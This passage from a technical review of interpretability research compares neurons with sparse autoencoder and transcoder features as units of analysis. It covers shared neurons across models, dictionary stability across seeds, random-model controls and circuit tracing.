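Mutual matching can pair up neurons even when the correlations are noise. Suppose two models have *N* neurons each and all the correlations between their neurons are independent random numbers. A given pair of neurons, one from each model, has a 1 in (2*N* − 1) chance of being each other's best match. There are *N*² possible pairs, so about half the neurons in each model would have a match.

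Real activations aren't independent, so Dravid and colleagues measured the chance level directly. They first matched untrained models, which produced few pairs and no steady growth with size. They then matched trained models after shuffling the text positions for one of them. This kept each neuron's overall set of activations but stopped them from lining up with the other model's activations on the same text. Only 20 to 100 pairs remained, again with no steady trend. Most of the thousands of matches between trained models therefore depend on their activations lining up on the same text.

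The image model DINOv3 is an exception to the scaling pattern. Its number of matches didn't rise steadily with size, although other image models had exponents similar to those of language models. This may be because DINOv3's training puts extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

### Are the shared neurons more selective?

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by the kurtosis of each neuron's effects on the vocabulary, the statistic used to identify prediction and suppression neurons. Average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons but stayed close to that of a bell curve for other neurons. The researchers call this growing gap the Neuron Polarization Effect.

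Part of the rise may come from how the groups are formed. Rosetta Neurons make up a smaller share of all neurons as models grow. If selective neurons are easier to match, Rosetta Neurons come mostly from the most selective ones, and narrowing the group from the top 17% to the top 5% would raise its average selectivity even if no neuron became more selective. A fairer test would compare the same percentile of neurons at every size.

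The text that activates Rosetta Neurons also changes with model size. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, the share of these neurons' top examples that came from code and mathematics grew as the models got larger, after adjusting for how common such text is in the corpus. Random samples of other neurons showed no such shift.

One Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B was highly specific to JavaScript. The researchers used its average activation to rank functions from a collection in six programming languages, and took the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens. The selection matched the real JavaScript subset with an F1 of 0.98, as good as asking the whole model to name the language. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, whose top examples in the Pile also looked like JavaScript, scored only 0.09, against 0.06 for random selection. This compares only two neurons, but it is another case in which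 naming a neuron from its top examples was misleading.

Dravid and colleagues also ran a better-controlled ablation than the GPT-2 study. They set 2,672 Rosetta Neurons in Pythia-160M to zero, then separately did the same to an equal number of other neurons in the same layers. Perplexity rose much more without the Rosetta Neurons, so neurons that two models share seem to matter more than average, at least in a small model.

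### A model of limited capacity

Why would the number of shared neurons grow more slowly than the total? Dravid and colleagues propose that features compete for neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature at rank *r* has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score *s*. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its most dedicated neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. The network then maximises

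the sum of r^(−β) × log(1 + sᵣ), with the sum of all sᵣ at most κN

The logarithm means that making a muddled feature cleaner helps more than perfecting one that is already clean. The limit κN means that the total isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The best allocation is

sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest, which stay in superposition. Under the model's assumptions, two networks that give a feature the same score *s* have neurons for it with a correlation of s / (1 + s). If a reliable match needs a score of 3, that is a correlation of 0.75. Here is an example with β = 2:

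| | Score at rank 1 | Score at rank 5 | Score at rank 10 | Features with a score of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, r₀ = 10 | 99 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Network with about four times the neurons, r₀ = 20 | 399 | 15 | 3 | 10 |

Quadrupling the number of neurons (N) doubles the number of shared features and makes the already shared ones cleaner. In general, the number of shared features grows as N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

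The model is attractive because it explains both the growing selectivity and the slower growth in matches. But the slower growth follows directly from the assumption that β is greater than 1, and nobody has measured β separately. Any exponent between 0 and 1 would fit some value of β. The researchers' simulation shows that the matching method would recover the predicted structure if it existed, but it doesn't settle whether the model is right, because it builds the predicted isolation scores into its artificial neurons.

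### When training should give each neuron one meaning

If training had only one best solution, apart from the order and scale of the neurons, then every model that reached it would have the same neurons. Mathematicians call this property identifiability. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study it for networks that learn to predict labels. They assume that hidden variables, such as how French or how legal a text is, generate each input and determine the probability of each label.

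If a network has at least as many neurons as there are independent combinations of variables that affect the label, the best solution provably represents these combinations linearly. With fewer neurons, the best solution generally distorts the variables nonlinearly. But even a linear solution can mix several variables in each neuron, so proving that each neuron represents one variable requires further assumptions. The network must have exactly as many neurons as variables, its activations must be non-negative with a fixed variance for each neuron, and training must favor small activations. The variables themselves must be non-negative and follow a particular type of distribution.

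A simplified case shows why these conditions matter. Suppose two independent variables each follow an exponential distribution with mean and variance 1. A neuron's activation is *p* times the first plus *q* times the second, where *p* and *q* are chosen so that its variance is 1. Its energy, the average squared activation, is its variance plus the square of its mean.

| *p* and *q* | Mean activation | Energy |
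|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 0.71 and −0.71 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron that carries one variable uses less energy than the one that adds the two variables. The neuron that subtracts one variable from the other uses even less, but its activation is sometimes negative, which the conditions rule out.

In simulations with five variables, only three of ten networks came close to representing one variable per neuron within a million training steps. When training also penalised large weights strongly enough, all ten did. With this penalty, networks came close even when their activations could be negative. Flipping the signs of some of the variables' values had a much larger effect. On a scale where 1 is a perfect one-to-one match, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.77 when 10% of the values were flipped, and to 0.05 when half were.

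The theorem shows that single-meaning neurons can be the best solution under some conditions, so they needn't be a coincidence. It doesn't show that neurons in language models should each have one meaning, because these models may not meet those conditions. The theorem requires equal numbers of features and neurons, but if superposition is right, language models have far more features than neurons. Activations in gated layers can also be strongly negative.

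Zhou and Klindt also tested their account's prediction that neurons with clearer meanings should have closer counterparts in other models. They compared the last feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama on 100,000 common words from Wikipedia, each presented on its own. Neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer matches, though the relationship was weaker than among four image models. In brain recordings from two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant. A simpler explanation is possible. A neuron that responds cleanly to a few similar words should be easy both to interpret and to match, whether or not training has found a unique best solution.

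### Common data and shared ancestry

A neuron that appears in separately trained models isn't an accident of one set of starting weights, but it could reflect either language in general or the text that the models have in common. The five GPT-2 models all learned from the same dataset. The families in the Rosetta study had different training sets, but web text collected by different teams covers much of the same material. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models on very different collections, such as only novels and only scientific papers, and counting the neurons that still match.

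Comparisons between fine-tuned models need even more care, because the models may not have been trained separately. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the units that matter most for reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images. Of the 6,312 such units across the two models, 4,703 (74.5%) were important in both. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models converge on similar internal pathways despite their different training.

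But both models started from the same Qwen2.5 language backbone, and the study matches units by their position in it. This makes sense only because the models began with the same units in the same places, so the overlap mainly shows that further training left many units in similar roles. The entity cells that stayed the same in the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B are the same kind of evidence. A useful baseline would be each model's overlap with the original backbone.

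Two models can also represent the same things in different places. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B on 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, Wilam found the units in each feed-forward layer's output that were active whenever the construct appeared. Wilam then scored the construct by the share of these units that stayed inactive when the same keyword appeared outside its usual role, such as in a comment.

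The constructs ranked similarly in the two code models, Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. However, for both languages, the scores peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. By contrast, the best matches among the GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed were usually at similar depths. Qwen and DeepSeek differ in their data, training and architecture, so Wilam can't tell from these two models alone which difference made the scores peak at different layers.

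The agreement in ranking is also weaker evidence of shared neurons than a direct match, because it doesn't pair up individual units between the two models. A keyword with many other uses tends to get a low score in any model, so some of the agreement may come from the programming languages themselves. Because the depths differ, someone who finds units for Python loops in layer 18 of one model can't assume they'll be in layer 18 of another.

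## Are learned features a better unit than neurons?

Only a small share of neurons have close counterparts in separately trained models, but learned features might match even where neurons don't. However, the sparse autoencoders that learn these features take a lot of computing to train and only approximate the model, so their features need some advantage over the model's own neurons to be worth using.

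### The case for features

The main theoretical argument for learned features comes from superposition. A dictionary can give a feature its own entry even when the model spreads that feature over several neurons.

One of the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

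One of the researchers also rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. A score above 8 meant a unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater couldn't form a guess about a typical neuron. A language model then used descriptions of the units to predict which tokens each one promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

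When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the layer's real activations, the model retained 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it retained 94.5%.

The learned features depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 entries, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, there were three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and suspect that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of a larger, fixed set of features. If so, researchers can't determine how many features the model has from any single dictionary.

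In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026). A later edition of Anthropic's study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), compares the features in a dictionary of one million with neurons. For 82% of the features tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

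The low correlations show that the dictionary found something other than single neurons, but not that the model uses what it found. This dictionary also rebuilt the residual stream, which contains the output of attention as well as feed-forward layers, so one would expect many of its features to have no matching neuron.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder can describe what a layer's output contains, but not how the layer produced it. A transcoder imitates the layer instead. It receives the input *x* of a feed-forward layer and learns to predict the output:

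fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

FF(x) ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has a vector eᵢ that detects a pattern in the residual stream and a vector dᵢ that it writes back. But there are usually more features than neurons, and the transcoder is trained so that only a few features are active at any one token. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer activate features in the next.

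A transcoder can produce roughly the same output as the layer but compute it differently. Measuring the error in its output wouldn't reveal this.

### Features and neurons on the same tests

Most studies of autoencoders compare one dictionary with another. Ye and colleagues instead ran neurons through SAEBench, a public set of tests for dictionaries, as if each neuron were a learned feature. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons at each token, and a model with random weights. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

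| Unit | Sparse probing | Description score | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.000 |
| Untrained model | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.007 |

The autoencoder, the neurons and the untrained model get similar scores on sparse probing. The autoencoder scores 0.019 higher than the neurons, with an uncertainty of about 0.16 on each score, and the untrained model is only 0.048 behind. In Llama-3.1-8B the three scores are 0.879, 0.876 and 0.837. A random network still preserves information about which words a text contains, which is probably enough for tasks such as telling one language from another.

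The autoencoder has a clearer lead over the full set of neurons on the description score, but keeping only the ten most active neurons nearly closes the gap. So much of the autoencoder's advantage on this test seems to come from leaving out weak activations. These scores also have the general flaws of automatic descriptions.

Absorption is a side effect of learning a sparse dictionary. A dictionary might have a feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". To keep few features active, training can leave the first one off whenever the second is on, so the general feature has an unexplained gap at "lion". Neurons show almost no absorption, but the same is true of the untrained model, so a low absorption score isn't evidence of a good unit.

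Autoencoders did better than neurons at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. In Gemma, autoencoders scored 0.170 on this test and neurons scored 0.041, although Ye and colleagues warn that the scores are highly unstable.

One of the researchers then read the top ten texts for 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind of unit the texts came from. The researcher found a pattern in 15 autoencoder features, 14 neurons and 27 transcoder features. Sixteen of the 27 transcoder patterns were superficial, such as a single word.

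The choice of examples may explain why Bricken and colleagues found a large gap, since their rater saw examples from the whole range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, obtained both results in one model, Gemma 3 4B, using an automatic test of how easily one can tell a unit's examples from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used top examples, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range. So a neuron's strongest activations are often about as consistent in meaning as a feature's, and its other meanings tend to appear in its weaker activations.

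### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The two methods can score similarly and still find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the vectors that 9,216 neurons and 16,384 transcoder features write. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Only 527 pairs had a similarity above 0.9, and 66% of the transcoder features had a similarity below 0.3 with every neuron. Of the unmatched features that the researchers examined, 28% had a clear conceptual meaning. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated concepts that the neurons mix together or created features that the layer doesn't use.

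Shabalin and Piotrowski made more progress by also comparing the detecting vectors. For gated neurons, this takes some preparation. When the gate's match is strong, Swish hardly changes it, so the activation is roughly (g · x)(k · x). This product equals

¼[((k + g) · x)² − ((k − g) · x)²]

Large positive activations therefore come from inputs along k + g, and large negative ones from inputs along k − g. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if the vectors it detects and writes both closely match those of one such unit, usually with a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

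They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. But they were active more than ten times as often as other features, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations. This helps explain why Ye and colleagues found so few matches when they counted every feature equally. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

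The neuron features also seem to account for most of what the transcoder gets right about how the layer works. The researchers compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was only about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of features that match 28 known arithmetic neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

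A transcoder can also rebuild details that matter little to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced a layer with its most active neurons plus a learned linear correction. This replacement rebuilt the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did but changed the model's predictions less. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to preserve predictions, whereas a transcoder is normally trained only to match the layer's output.

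A layer's output is a sum of its neurons' contributions, so copying the most important neurons is an efficient way to predict it. It therefore isn't surprising that a good imitation of the layer would contain copies of its neurons. These copies are evidence about how the layer computes, but they don't rule out concepts that the model represents by combining many neurons.

### Circuits built from neurons

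Neurons also do well when researchers want the smallest set of units that explains a behaviour. They looked much worse than autoencoder features in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers counted the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output as "neurons". Arora and colleagues removed much of this disadvantage by using neuron activations instead.

That still left neurons slightly behind autoencoder features when the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons. They closed the rest of the gap with a different ranking method called RelP. For a pair of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", a neuron's score is

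score = (a − a′) × slope

Here *a* and *a′* are the neuron's activations on the two prompts. The slope is the rate at which the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes with the activation, calculated in a simplified copy of the model. The copy follows these rules:

- The divisor in each normalisation step stays fixed at its value for this prompt.
- So do the shares that each attention head gives to earlier tokens.
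- Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The copy fixes that number.
- Where two quantities are multiplied together, as in a gated neuron, each gets half the usual slope.

The last two rules keep the credit from adding up to more than the real effect. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, the slope with respect to the first number is 3, so the first number gets a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. The second also gets 6, for a total of 12, twice the actual product. Halving both slopes brings the total down to 6. Swish of 1 is about 0.73, but its true slope there is about 0.93, so using that slope would give too much credit. The fixed multiplier gives a credit equal to the output.

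RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while the researchers used ten for integrated gradients. They used 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types to choose neurons, then tested them on 40 other pairs. The circuit had about 200 neurons, counting each neuron separately at each token, and did as well as one of similar size built from a public set of autoencoder features. Further tests on two Gemma models supported the result.

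Unlike neurons, an autoencoder's features also leave an error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. If this error affects the answer, the circuit has to include it as an unexplained unit.

Anthropic researchers had earlier used transcoders that write to several layers at once to study how a different model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues described six groups of neurons for the same question, which match the earlier categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The agreement is impressive, but they knew the earlier categories when they chose and grouped the neurons. Some labels are also loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons is mainly about Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons favours words that end in "un".

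Neurons don't always do better than learned features. On 30 prompts, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of the computation from prompt to answer passes through the selected units rather than through leftover error. When they allowed 10 to 100 active units, one public family of transcoders did better than neurons, but another type did not.

### Random models and random dictionaries

A dictionary could mostly describe structure already in the text, rather than anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained autoencoders on the trained models, on models with randomly redrawn weights, and on models as they were before any training. As a further control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated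 word got a different vector each time.

Only that last control reduced description scores to roughly chance. The random models kept enough of the structure of language to produce features that a language model could describe, such as a feature for a particular word.

Trained and random models still had different kinds of features. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract properties, while in random models the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description scores didn't reflect this difference because a feature for a single word, such as "nature", is easy to describe.

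Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control and reached a conclusion more favourable to features. When they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, most of the features they could interpret responded to single tokens. This is consistent with the Pythia results, where the gap in description scores between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues also argue that their autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, not on how the rest of the model used them. If a feature that responds to Arabic also raises the scores of Arabic tokens, that connection must come from the model.

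Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the dictionary instead. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random starting values:

- In a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change.
- In a frozen encoder, the detecting vectors are random and never change.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

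The soft-frozen dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on every test. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance and 0.88 against 0.90 on descriptions. The two kinds scored about the same on a test of editing facts, such as which country Paris is in.

Soft-frozen dictionaries can still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The success of these dictionaries is therefore only weak evidence that random directions are good enough.

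The strictly frozen versions are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. On sparse probing, a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training. But explained variance fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and only about 30% of features with a frozen encoder had description scores above 0.7. On the editing test, frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for trained ones. The editing score averages how often the edit changes the right fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

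Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the most common features. Real activations have many more dimensions, so their features may interfere less, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data fairly well while getting most of the features wrong.

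Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself, which is a fair reading of the evidence. The experiments show that several standard scores aren't enough to establish that a dictionary is good, but trained dictionaries may still contain more than random ones.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a dictionary recovers the model's own features, training it again from a different random start should give the same result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two such dictionaries to maximize the average similarity within pairs. They counted a feature as shared if its detecting vector and its direction each had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

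Only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B were shared with a second dictionary, compared with 42% in a smaller one for Pythia-160M. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had excellent descriptions. A feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a detection score of 0.865, but its closest match in a second dictionary was almost unrelated.

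A missing feature may mean that the second run divided up the same information differently. Suppose the model uses three dimensions for a group of related properties. One dictionary might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn these:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

Both sets cover the same space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries would have no matching directions.

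Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. As a group, the features that almost never reappeared still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run.

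These unstable features also mattered less. Removing stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number more than made up for the unstable features being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings, or fragments of words, 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

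Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many runs and built new dictionaries from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, the new dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. At least in a small model, researchers may be able to get stable features without losing much accuracy.

The share of stable features depends on how the dictionaries are trained. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries for Pythia-70M at each of three levels of sparsity. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features appeared in all three dictionaries. With 128, 56% did, and with 256, only 3.4%. Many features in the dictionaries with 256 were rarely active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Longer training greatly increased the share of stable features. All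 the runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single run. The best single predictor was how closely other features' directions in the same dictionary surrounded its own. Crowded features were more likely to reappear in other runs, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Combining this measure with five other simple ones ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time.

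For transcoders, neuron features account for much of the stability. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features in each transcoder | Shared by both seeds | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of shared features. The final count is close to 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if we count each neuron's two signs separately. For much of the dictionary, the starting point of training determines what the features look like. In one type of transcoder, many of the features that weren't shared stayed near their random starting directions. When the researchers started training from the neurons' directions instead, the share of features whose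 detecting vectors resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy.

### Features in separately trained models

Retraining the dictionary tests the method. To learn whether models share features, researchers have to retrain the model as well. Bricken and colleagues did this with two one-layer models that differed only in their seed, and looked for counterparts of four features:

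| Feature | Correlation with its match in the other model |
|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 |
| Base64 text | 0.85 |

The Hebrew feature had a correlation of only 0.1 with the best-matching neuron in its own model, but it correlated far more strongly with a feature in a different model. One would expect this if both models represent Hebrew but spread it over neurons differently. However, the researchers chose features that are easy to test, and all four concern text with a distinctive set of characters.

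*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim et al., 2024) extends the comparison to models that differ in more than their seed, and finds similar feature spaces across them, especially in the middle layers. As with the two sets of three directions, comparing whole spaces can reveal a similarity even when individual features have no exact match.

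Crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders avoid the matching step by learning one dictionary for several layers or models at once. A feature that helps reconstruct the activations of two models gives researchers a common label for both. But the training favors features that serve both models, so a shared feature is weaker evidence than a match between two dictionaries trained independently. As with matching neurons, some of the agreement may come from running both models on the same text, and repeating the comparison on two untrained models would show how much.

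### Choosing a unit

Neurons are the better place to start when tracing how a particular model reaches an answer, especially in the later layers. They need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and are the same for everyone who studies the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 of the most active neurons per layer and treating positive and negative activations as separate units. Researchers following a model through training can also use its neurons at every checkpoint without fitting a new dictionary each time.

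Learned features are more useful for very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, and checked whether the text that activated each one most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons. Yet probes on the neurons detected the phrases with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. The neurons together carry the information, but a single neuron is almost never dedicated to one phrase, so a researcher who wants to find such patterns by browsing needs the learned features.

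Features can also help interpret neurons that have several meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 become active, each with several meanings. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such combinations as units, so it is best to treat the feature as a hypothesis to test on the neurons.

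An ordinary probe may be enough if the goal is only to detect a concept that researchers can already label. Earlier work found that autoencoder features did no better than standard logistic regression across 113 classification tasks.

Claims about a single learned feature need more support than a good description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting how consistently features reappear across random seeds, alongside reconstruction error. If a feature doesn't reappear, it may still be sound to study the region of activation space it belongs to.

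Changing a model's behaviour is harder with either unit. When a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was raised to five times its maximum, the model advised walking across the bridge instead of walking to a nearby shop. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

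Neurons may compare better with learned features as architectures change. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small feed-forward layers and so have far more neurons in total. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron's top example contained the right two-word phrase 20.1% of the time, compared with almost never in ordinary models. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, but a transcoder that large is rarely practical for mixtures of experts.
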